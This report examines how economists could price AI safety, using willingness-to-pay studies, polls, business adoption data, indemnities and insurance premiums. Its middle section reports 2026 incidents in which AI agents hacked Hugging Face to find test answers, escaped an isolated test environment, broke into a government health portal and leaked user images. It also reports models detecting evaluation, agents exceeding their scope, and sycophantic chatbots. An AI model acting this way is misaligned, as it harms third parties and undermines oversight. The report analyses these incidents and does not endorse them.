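The bids did contain some information about privacy. When participants could revise their bids after learning what had happened in the first round, those whose preference data had leaked raised them by 3.65 coins, and those whose demographic data had leaked raised them by 2.86. People who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. In the second round, people who had obtained the label had nearly four times the odds of using the AI as those without it. Higher bidders were more likely to get the label, which may explain part of that difference.

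### Bids for a more agreeable chatbot

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected bids for chatbots themselves from 530 people in 52 countries who had rated AI models for an earlier study. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model from Meta. The researchers had trained the second on the earlier participants' pooled preferences, and the third to adapt to each individual as well. The fourth received a written description of the person it was talking to. After each conversation, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, from $0 to $10.

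Relative to the ordinary model, people bid 43 cents a week more for the individually trained model, 33 cents more for the one trained on pooled preferences, and 22 cents less for the one with the written description. The largest premium is about $22 a year. The 10-cent gap between the two trained models could be due to chance.

The bids were hypothetical. Kirk and colleagues explained the random-price rule and tested whether participants understood it, but sold no subscriptions, so participants lost nothing by bidding untruthfully. The model that participants bid the most for was also the one they rated highest in 72% of cases. The favourite suggested by their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first, matched the one they reported in only 30% to 39% of cases, not far above the 25% expected by chance with four models. Behaviour isn't necessarily the better guide, since people may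 write more to a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding them.

The most important finding for safety is that the trained models were more sycophantic, meaning that they praised people and agreed with them too readily. Each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale went with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects on users. People may therefore offer more money for a trait that is bad for them. They can notice flattery within a few minutes, but they can't learn from a conversation how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon.

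Both experiments put prices on privacy and usefulness, not on catastrophe.

### Hypothetical money and protest answers

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. Respondents may overstate what they would pay because they want to appear responsible or forget their other bills. They may also say yes to encourage a developer to offer a safer version that they don't intend to buy. Studies of privacy illustrate the problem. Erlei and colleagues recount that people who say they care about privacy often give their data away for a little convenience, and that in field experiments many consumers have refused to pay even a small premium for a more private option.

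To get more realistic answers, researchers can remind respondents of their budgets, count a yes only if the respondent is sure of it, or explain that policymakers will use the results. They can't check whether these methods work for an AI catastrophe, because they have no real purchase or binding vote to compare the answers with.

Protest answers usually lower the estimate. A person may offer nothing because they think the developer should pay, or because they don't believe the money would make anyone safer. In a September 2026 poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Many of them would probably object to paying those companies to make their own products safer.

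The usual remedy is to ask everyone who offers nothing why, but the researcher must then decide how to treat answers given in protest. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people offer $5 and 40 offer nothing, 25 of them in protest. The average is $3 if the researcher counts the protesters as zeros and $4 if the researcher excludes them. Both figures could be too low, because the protesters may care about safety more than anyone else.

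Asking people how much compensation they would demand for accepting the risk would probably produce far larger figures than asking what they would pay for a safer system. In the privacy experiments that Erlei and colleagues review, people often demanded sizeable sums to reveal sensitive facts but wouldn't pay small sums to protect them.

### The same $5 for very different risks

Suppose people say they would pay $5 a month, or $60 a year, for a rule that lowers everyone's yearly chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Dividing $60 by 1 in 10,000 gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $600,000. If a second, randomly chosen group also offers $5 a month, but for a cut of 1 in 1,000,000, the implied VSL is $60 million.

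| Cut in the yearly risk of death | VSL implied by $5 a month | Yearly WTP at a VSL of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $600,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $6 million | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $60 million | $10 |

Asking about cuts of different sizes is called a scope test, and these respondents failed it. The two groups value their lives equally, and the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the number the researcher put in the question. The researcher could have gotten the usual $10 million by describing the cut as 6 in a million.

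Scope insensitivity means giving nearly the same WTP for risk reductions of very different sizes. Limited income can't fully explain it here, because many households that offer $60 a year could afford to pay more for a reduction worth $1,000. Respondents may favour safety and think $5 is a reasonable addition to a monthly bill. If so, their answers are a poor guide to how much they would pay for any particular reduction in risk.

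Using separate groups makes the test stricter, because someone who sees both cuts will probably offer more for the larger one just to be consistent. Even a statistically clear difference between the groups may not be enough. If one group offered $7 a month for the larger cut and the other offered $5 for the smaller, the two implied values of life would still be about 70 times apart.

### Odds that people don't accept

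Respondents can also fail a scope test because they don't believe the researcher's numbers. If both groups assume the rule would remove the same amount of danger, they can reasonably offer the same $5. Researchers can check for this by asking respondents afterwards how large they thought the reduction was.

The public's estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. The think tank Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in one of its surveys of American adults, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 1% is a little over 1 in 10,000 a year and 15% is about 20 in 10,000. Someone who believes the chance is 15% won't easily accept a survey question that puts the whole risk at 1 in 10,000.

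A researcher could ask each person how likely they think the catastrophe is and then how much they would pay to eliminate the risk. If someone who believes the 15% estimate offered $5 a month, the implied value of a statistical life would be only about $30,000. That person probably meant by 15% that extinction is quite possible, and would not bet or budget on the number, so we shouldn't conclude from the offer that they place little value on their life.

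Giving a range of probabilities is more honest when experts disagree, but it changes what the question measures. In the data-leak experiment, the privacy threat deterred people only when they were given a range centred on 30% instead of 30% exactly. A survey that gave the chance of catastrophe as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 might similarly measure people's dislike of not knowing the odds as well as their fear of the event. Researchers can separate the two only by giving some groups a single probability and others a range around it.

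### High concern without a price

A brief search found no survey that asks people what they would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes fairly close. Its respondents chose between proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were responsible, and whether the rules were national or international. None had a cost attached, so the choices can show how strongly people prefer safety to innovation but not how much they would pay for safety.

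Many polls measure concern about AI. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". People who accept a delay are giving something up for safety, but the question left out how long the delay would last and what they would lose by it. Someone willing to wait a week would therefore give the same answer as someone willing to wait ten years.

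About 8 in 10 Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Nearly as many say this about protecting workers, and most say it about limiting environmental harm and about economic growth. Respondents can rate all these goals highly because questions about importance don't require them to give up one for another.

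The answers a poll offers also affect how drastic people seem. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered slowing down as a separate option that month, 47% chose it and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI but not to stop it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that support for banning nearby data centres fell from 57% to 38% when respondents could choose standards instead.

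Stated beliefs are also hard to convert into money. In the Politico poll, 17% of people said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Taken literally, that belief would justify giving up nearly everything to prevent it. Another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these groups make up 63%, well above the 48% who wanted a pause.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and found that 70% wanted AI regulated, yet 72% worried about it little or not at all in daily life. These answers may be consistent, since a person can sensibly support a rule that binds everyone but see no point in worrying, or in paying more, alone. But *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* cautions that people who agree that AI risk should be a global priority may not support particular measures. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested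 campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children were the most effective themes, while existential risk was the least likely to mobilise them.

Concern also varies over time and between polls. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 44%. Polls also differ on which age group is more worried. AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. The Los Angeles Times reports more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, but in response to a different question, about the speed of AI development.

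Answers differ most between prompted questions, which mention AI, and open ones, where people have to think of it themselves. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. YouGov had asked the British public a similar question in 2023, but let them pick up to three threats from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
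|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The figure for AI is nearly twice as high in the right-hand column, even though the percentages there should be lower, because people given the list picked about two causes on average while most people in the open survey named three. The figure for nuclear war is also higher, but Rethink Priorities counted answers about war in general separately. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may fear looking silly if they bring it up themselves.

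Open questions can also understate concern, because respondents can give only a few answers. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 to name the most important problem facing the country, 29% named some aspect of government, 20% immigration, 11% the economy and 8% inflation. A person who named immigration might still pay to reduce the danger from AI.

Researchers surveying willingness to pay have to describe the catastrophe before they can ask people what they would pay for a safer system. The survey would therefore measure what people would pay once their attention had been drawn to the danger, but most customers choose a chatbot without anyone pointing it out.

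## What adoption and switching reveal

Purchases have one advantage over survey answers because buyers spend their own money. A purchase can set an upper or lower limit on what a buyer thinks safety is worth, though it seldom reveals the exact value. The second half of 2026 also offered a rough test, because from July several AI companies disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission, and alarmed customers could leave.

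### The limit a purchase sets

If a user keeps a $20 monthly plan when an equally capable, safer plan costs $25, the extra safety must be worth less than $5 a month to that user. If the user switches, it must be worth at least $5. With enough buyers and different price gaps, an economist could estimate how this value varies across the market.

Real products also differ in capability, and switching takes effort. Call the monthly value of the extra safety s, the price gap g, the value of any capability the user would lose q, and the monthly cost of switching c. The user stays if

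s < g + q + c

Suppose a safer system costs $5 a month more than the user's current one, and the user values the extra safety at s a month. If the safer system is worse at coding, which the user counts as a loss of $10 a month, and switching costs the equivalent of another $5 a month, staying shows only that s is below $20. If the safer system is instead more capable, which the user values at $10 a month, and switching is free, moving shows only that s is above −$5, so the user may not value the extra safety at all.

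The $5 limit therefore holds only if the systems are equally capable, the buyer can see the difference in safety, and the alternative is real and cheap to switch to. For the limit to measure the whole danger, the harm must, in addition, fall on the buyer.

AI suppliers seldom stay equally capable for long. Much of the evidence on business customers comes from Ramp, a US corporate card and bill payment company that can count how many of its customers pay each AI supplier. In The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian says newcomers can disrupt the industry's leaders within months. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the average price of a million tokens (the fragments of text by which suppliers charge) fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 about six months later. Price changes of that size would make a small premium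 for safety hard to detect.

Buyers can't see the chance of a catastrophe, and developers have trouble measuring it, so buyers can hardly compare suppliers' residual risks. In a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic said that its models may detect when they are being evaluated, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

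In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian calls the cost of moving between models minimal. Even very large customers can leave. Two that provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 had no long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. But a customer looking for a safer supplier would have struggled to identify one, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed incidents. Giving up AI altogether would mean losing all its benefits, which makes q so large that staying reveals almost nothing about how the customer prices the remaining risk.

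Most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on people other than the user. In the one-billion-user example, even a selfish user who was certain that the event would happen this year would gain only a thousandth of a cent by switching to a harmless system. In an ordinary accident, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, the customer bears the loss. We can therefore learn more from purchases about how buyers value reliability than about how they value human survival.

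### The 2026 incidents

On July 21, OpenAI said that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models, while looking for answers to a test. Anthropic then searched its systems and found that its agents had also left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Google and Meta followed with their own disclosures. Reuters, as cited by Hindustan Times, counted more than 15 OpenAI-related incidents that came to light within two months. Australia's prime minister described one of them at the United Nations, in which agents had broken into a government health data portal in June.

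OpenAI also revealed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It paused training of its most capable models and held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack.

The leaked images harmed users directly, but Hugging Face and the Australian government were harmed as outsiders, whether or not they also bought OpenAI's products. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors about this kind of danger, saying its models might gain access to third-party systems against the user's original intent. A business could find all this alarming and still see little new danger to itself.

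### Payments before and after

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that Anthropic believes the market will reward companies for making AI reliable and secure. If that is right, a supplier should lose customers after a series of security failures.

Ramp's monthly figures are the closest thing to a test. The August figures come from Ramp. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the October figures, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the September total. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from a reported monthly change.

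| Share of Ramp's business customers paying | July 2026 | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 43.5%* | 43.8% | 43.7%* | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 39.7%* | 39.8% | 40.6%* | 40.6% |
| Any AI supplier | – | 55.2%* | 55.9% | 56.8% |

Between July and October, OpenAI's share rose by about 0.9 percentage points and Anthropic's by about 1.3. Growth was slow, and Ramp had already described adoption as decelerating in August, but there was no mass departure. A change of a tenth of a point means little, since late transactions can change the figures for earlier months.

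The shares could still hide a reaction. If 500 firms leave a supplier and 600 others join, its share reflects only the net gain of 100. Many firms also pay more than one supplier. In October the shares for Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 85.4%, although only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both. That is about half of the firms that paid for AI. Those firms could move most of their work from one supplier to the other while still paying both, which would leave the shares unchanged.

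How fast the shares were growing before the incidents is also unclear. For the point in spring when Anthropic overtook OpenAI, The Decoder gives shares of 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI, while a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), gives 41% and 39%. Ramp has presumably changed its sample or counting method, so the older figures can't be used as a baseline for the autumn.

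Ramp's customers aren't typical of American business either. They lean towards technology, and many large companies use other payment providers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the result as more than half of "all businesses", a claim the sample can't support. Other measures give very different levels. Benaich reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation regularly used AI. McKinsey finished that survey on June 8, six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so it can't show a reaction to the disclosure. None of these figures covers households, whose cancellations would not appear in business payments.

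Business customers respond to other product features. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* finds that many remain sensitive to the cost of the most advanced models. In August, Сизов reported that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers in the third quarter. Kharazian credited the quality of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said that Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointed, given its price and its data storage requirements, under which Anthropic had to keep users' data for 30 days. Buyers bear the price and the loss of privacy themselves, so it makes sense that they would react more to those than to a break-in at another company.

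### Thirteen times the revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 30, 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to the journalist Andrew Moran. About half came in the third quarter. WGCU puts first-half revenue at $16.3 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion.

Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, which the nine-month comparison doesn't show. Third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than second-quarter revenue, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $4.7 billion for the first. Revenue had therefore more than doubled between the first and second quarters. Someone looking for an effect of the incidents could point to this slowdown.

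There are other explanations. thezvi blames disappointing models, Fable's data retention, strong competition from OpenAI and possibly the season. Government action may also have mattered. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and that Anthropic disabled both for all customers in response until the department lifted the restrictions. Revenue also reflects the choices of few buyers. Among Ramp's customers, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

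Median monthly AI spending per employee among the top 1% of businesses fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, just after the disclosures. Ramp suggests that the drop occurred because engineers were on holiday, suppliers had cut prices and some companies had made cheaper models the default. By October the median was about $10,200. The estimate is volatile because the group is small, but the October figure is hard to reconcile with a lasting pullback by the biggest spenders.

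### A ban, and shorter leashes for agents

The US government did stop buying from Anthropic, but not because of the incidents. In February, five months before OpenAI's disclosure, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. WGCU traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The ban therefore penalised a supplier for restricting what its systems could do, so a lost contract is not always a sign of concern about safety.

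Companies can also keep using a product but give it less freedom. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a large shift of this kind in VentureBeat's surveys. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents either let the agents make some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

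A larger share of the August survey's 140 respondents made the final decisions on AI purchases than before, but that doesn't explain the fall, since the figure for this group alone dropped from 88% to 61%. However, both samples were VentureBeat readers and panel members who had chosen to take part, and Plumb says the data do not establish a cause. Respondents' own experience may have mattered more than Hugging Face. Of those whose organisations tested AI before release, 61% had seen at least one system pass its tests and then fail in front of customers in the past year.

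Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, so the loss of trust in unsupervised agents did not extend to everything OpenAI supplied. Respondents also did not put more emphasis on safety testing, as the share who expected safety and policy evaluation to be their fastest-growing reliability investment fell from 16% in July to 11% in August.

The amount a company spends on human review puts a lower limit on what it would pay to avoid errors. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes a month and an engineer spends $20 worth of time checking each one. A company that freely chooses to keep the checks must expect at least $20,000 a month of benefit from them. If their only purpose is to prevent a $1 million accident, the company must think they lower its monthly chance of such an accident by at least 2 percentage points, unless it is also paying a risk premium.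 These numbers are invented, but a researcher with real review costs could do the same calculation. The result would cover only the company's own losses, including any harm to outsiders it expected to pay for.

Other surveys suggest that companies were worried well before July. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* reports that nearly six in ten technology chiefs surveyed by IBM named security and compliance as top barriers to using more agents. Their organisations had averaged 54 agent incidents in the previous year, counting any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct.

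Many other companies have had trouble with their agents. In a survey reported by Mascellino (2026), 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. In a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers, 31% had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or a customer (TechRadar, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*).

Another IBM-commissioned survey, of 3,221 executives in Europe and the Gulf, ran from September 14 to 24, when the incidents were well known. In 80% of organisations, an AI incident had reached the board or senior leaders within the past year, but only 40% of those organisations had changed their governance policy in response, according to Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*. The organisations that changed their policy make up about a third of the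 sample. Some of the others may have fixed the problem without changing a policy. Both IBM and Dataiku, the company that commissioned the Harris Poll, sell products or services for managing AI, so they have an interest in publicising such problems.

The concern lasted into November, when *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) listed agents' permissions among the challenges that seven technology leaders foresaw for 2027. The leaders expected to keep using agents and were discussing how to control them.

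### Growth alongside fear

An incident can attract customers as well as deter them. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, which frightened people but also demonstrated considerable skill. A company that wants to find the flaws in its own software could see that as a reason to buy. Suppose an incident leads 3 of every 100 potential customers to stay away and another 5 to sign up. Adoption rises by 2 points, and that total doesn't show that fear kept anyone away. Even managers who think the danger is serious may renew a contract to keep up with their rivals.

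The disclosures may also have changed the products on offer. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests, so its later sales depended on what it was willing to release as well as what customers wanted. Slower sales growth would not necessarily mean buyers had become more cautious.

### Indemnities as an implicit price

Contracts can remove a buyer's remaining reason to avoid a risky supplier. When an AI supplier indemnifies a customer, it promises to cover certain losses or legal claims the customer may face, so the customer is buying a service and a kind of insurance for a single price.

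Suppose a company that uses AI agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of facing a $50 million claim from someone the agents harm. An uncapped indemnity would cover $50,000 a year in expected losses, and one capped at $5 million would cover $5,000. If the company would accept the cap only for a discount of at least $60,000 a year, it values the missing cover at $45,000 for the expected loss plus a $15,000 risk premium. An economist could therefore estimate a price for the residual risk by observing the same customers choose between capped and uncapped contracts. Usually, though, the indemnity is negotiated along with other terms and has no separate price.

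*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses some uncapped indemnities. They suggest that some customers want protection and that Anthropic thinks the business it gains is worth the open-ended liability. But an uncapped indemnity can still be narrow in scope. Indemnities in software contracts often cover copyright or patent claims, and an indemnity of that kind would pay nothing for damage done by a runaway agent.

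Even a broad indemnity is worth only what the supplier can pay. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, and Moran puts the proceeds of its share offering at $81.3 billion, which brings the total to $213 billion. If one faulty model left 10,000 customers with claims of $50 million each, Anthropic would owe $500 billion. Those funds would cover at most 43% of that, even if it had no other debts. Economists call a company judgment-proof when the damages it causes exceed its assets and insurance, because a court can't make it pay the rest.

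Customers could insist on insurance before they adopt a system, but suppliers can't always get enough cover. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic concedes that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic also warns that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

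An indemnified customer may therefore count some losses as covered even though nobody could pay them. People outside the contract are even worse off, since an indemnity protects the customer from claims they bring and promises them nothing. Chakravorti (2026) similarly complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus has little on the risks to everyone else.

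### Comparing suppliers around a disclosure

A researcher could isolate the effect of an incident by comparing the supplier involved with one that was not. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the unaffected supplier's change in customers from the affected supplier's change over the same period. Anything that changes both equally, such as the August holidays, cancels out.

In August, OpenAI's share of Ramp's customers rose by 0.09 percentage points and Anthropic's by 0.34. OpenAI gained 0.25 points less than Anthropic, or about 175 firms in a sample of 70,000. In September, OpenAI gained roughly 0.9 points relative to Anthropic, more than reversing its apparent relative loss in August.

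Anthropic is also a poor comparison, because it disclosed break-ins of its own. If the news frightens customers away from both companies equally, the method finds no effect. The method also counts each customer that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic twice, because the move lowers one share and raises the other. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, looks like a better comparison, since it is not among the four laboratories whose incidents Hindustan Times describes. Its share rose by 2.2 points in October to 6.3%, but that was three months after the Hugging Face disclosure, and Kharazian attributes the rise to its coding product and a popular agent.

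A better study would use daily or weekly spending by individual firms and focus on incidents that became public well after they happened, such as the June break-in in Australia. The model's abilities don't change on the day of the announcement, so a sudden change in spending is more likely to come from the news. The study would exclude weeks with a major model release or price cut, and check that the suppliers had been growing at similar rates beforehand. Ideally, it would also separate spending on agents that act alone from spending on ordinary chatbots, and customers with broad indemnities from those without. If only the customers without indemnities cut back, they were probably worried about their own liability.

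An experiment could measure how much safety information is worth to customers in dollars. A marketplace that sells access to several models could show an independent safety rating to randomly chosen customers and randomly vary the price gap between the safer and less safe models. The measure would be the price cut needed to win back customers who had seen a model's poor rating. For a catastrophic risk, selfish customers would still pay close to nothing for safety, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

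## How an insurer sets a premium for a loss that has never happened

An insurer has to quantify the risk of an AI catastrophe before it can sell a policy, whereas a customer can keep an AI subscription without doing so. If the policy covers legal claims by people an AI system harms, the premium has to account for their losses even though they bought nothing. A fire insurer can base its estimates on decades of claims, but no such record exists for an AI catastrophe, so the insurer has to assume how likely the event is, how much it would cost and how many policyholders it would affect at once.

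### The parts of a premium

A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and the cost of capital. Claims exceed premiums in a bad year, so the insurer keeps a reserve of its owners' money, and the owners want a return for putting it at risk. If the insurer is unsure how likely a loss is, it adds a further loading to the premium.

Suppose an insurer sells 50 policies that each pay $500 million if a disaster strikes the policyholder. Every policy has a 1% chance of paying out in full each year, so its expected annual loss is $5 million. The insurer holds enough capital to pay all claims in at least 99.5% of years, and the capital costs it 8% a year. These numbers are invented.

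If the policies are independent, the chance of no claims in a year is 60.5%, of one claim 30.6%, of two 7.6% and of three 1.2%. Capital for two losses would cover only 98.6% of years, and capital for three would cover 99.8%, so the insurer holds capital for three. If all 50 policyholders instead depend on one AI model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $25 billion and has to hold that full amount in capital.

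| | 50 independent policies | 50 policies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per policy | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total capital | $1.5 billion | $25 billion |
| Capital per policy | $30 million | $500 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $2.4 million | $40 million |
| Premium before expenses | $7.4 million | $45 million |

The expected loss is the same in both columns, so the whole difference in price comes from correlation. If expenses are 20% of the final premium, the customer pays $9.25 million in the first case and $56.25 million in the second.

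Not knowing the probability raises the premium in a similar way. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 90% chance that the true yearly probability is 0.5%, and a 10% chance that it is 5.5%. The average is still 1%, so the expected loss doesn't change. But if the higher figure is right, it applies to all 50 policies, and a year with many claims becomes much more likely. The insurer now needs capital for six losses, and the premium before expenses rises from $7.4 million to $9.8 million. An insurer that also doubts the 90% and 10% estimates would charge even more.

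Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for AI policies:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

Exposure means how much the customer uses AI, and the next two factors adjust for the system's design and the customer's industry. The accumulation loading accounts for the possibility that one cause produces losses for many policyholders. In the example, the loading would be 1.48 for the independent policies and 9 for those that fail together, if the other adjustments are set to 1 and the return on capital replaces a profit margin.

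Real policies fall between the two columns. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault at one of them could affect thousands of policyholders. But each company runs several kinds of model, and most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect that to change quickly.

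An insurer can also meet the 99.5% standard without holding any extra capital for a shared disaster. Suppose the 50 policies are mostly independent, but a single event could hit them all, and each policy's total chance of a claim is still 1%. If the shared event has a 0.6% chance each year, the insurer must hold the full $25 billion and charge $45 million per policy. If the chance is 0.4%, capital for three losses still meets the standard and the premium stays at $7.4 million. If the event then happened, the insurer would have about $1.9 billion in capital and premiums to pay $25 billion in claims. A catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, like the one in the first worked example, would usually add nothing to the capital this insurer has to hold.

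### Which AI losses are insurable

In 1982, Berliner set out eight criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense them to six:

- Randomness: the loss happens by chance.
- Assessability: the insurer can estimate its probability and size.
- Independence: one policyholder's loss doesn't make another's more likely.
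- Bounded loss: there is a limit to how large it can be.
- Economic feasibility: buyer and insurer can agree on a premium.
- No intentional act or moral hazard: the policyholder doesn't cause the loss on purpose or take less care because of the insurance.

They then apply the six criteria to a range of AI losses, of which the table gives seven.

| Loss | Criteria in doubt | Criteria failed |
|---|---|---|
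| False outputs (hallucination) | None | None |
| Performance that decays as real data change (model drift) | None | None |
| Biased decisions | Assessability, independence, feasibility | None |
| An agent whose design lets attackers steal data | Randomness, assessability, feasibility, intent | None |
| Employees using AI without approval | Randomness, assessability, bounded loss, feasibility | Intent |
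| A company misleading investors about its AI | Randomness, assessability | Feasibility, intent |
| Failure of a model that many policyholders share | Assessability | Independence, bounded loss, feasibility |

Several of the problem cases have little to do with insurance theory. An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages outside the company. The sensible remedy is to remove one of these abilities before buying cover. Misleading investors is an old problem, and insurers have never wanted to pay for deliberate misstatements. Leung and colleagues regard only the failure of a shared model as a new obstacle to insurance.

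A shared failure is also harder to identify and measure than a hurricane, which has a name and a wind speed. A model might start giving wrong answers to one class of questions after an update, or a regulator might order its withdrawal. Either event would affect every company using the model at once, and there is no obvious scale for its severity. Leung and colleagues argue that a premium covering the largest possible shared loss would be more than any customer would plausibly pay.

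Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, in which over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated cover of generative AI. Correlation raises the price about sixfold in the 50-policy example. The 10% is a hypothetical minimum, so some of those leaders might pay much more, but the survey falls far short of showing demand at six times the price.

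The passes in the table are less certain than they look. Leung and colleagues count pricing as feasible partly because several insurers already quote a price, but a quote doesn't show that the price is right. They also report a companion study that compared the cover on offer with 3,054 recorded AI incidents. Seven products were marketed as covering model drift, although the records contained no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent loss. The records may miss model drift because it is gradual and often goes unnoticed. Even so, the number of products for sale is weak evidence of how often a loss occurs.

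Whether losses are independent can depend on their cause. False outputs count as independent when each company's system makes its own mistakes, but as a shared-model failure when a faulty update makes one model produce the same falsehoods for every company using it. Insurers can exclude faults in the underlying model, but Trout and colleagues point out that without detailed logs, it is often impossible to tell such a fault from a mistake in the customer's own setup.

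A catastrophe that killed millions would meet these criteria even less well, because its probability is hard to assess and the claims would arrive together. Trout and colleagues say that no institution can insure against extinction, but they hope that insuring lesser disasters with similar causes would help control that risk. For example, an insurer might require better security for models that terrorists might steal.

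### Pricing without past losses

Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, can estimate the size of many AI losses from similar losses that didn't involve AI. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text exposes its owner to much the same claim as an employee who does so. Trout and colleagues recommend estimating the worst case through red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. If sustained attacks can't get an agent to make an unauthorised payment, the underwriter can assume a lower maximum loss.

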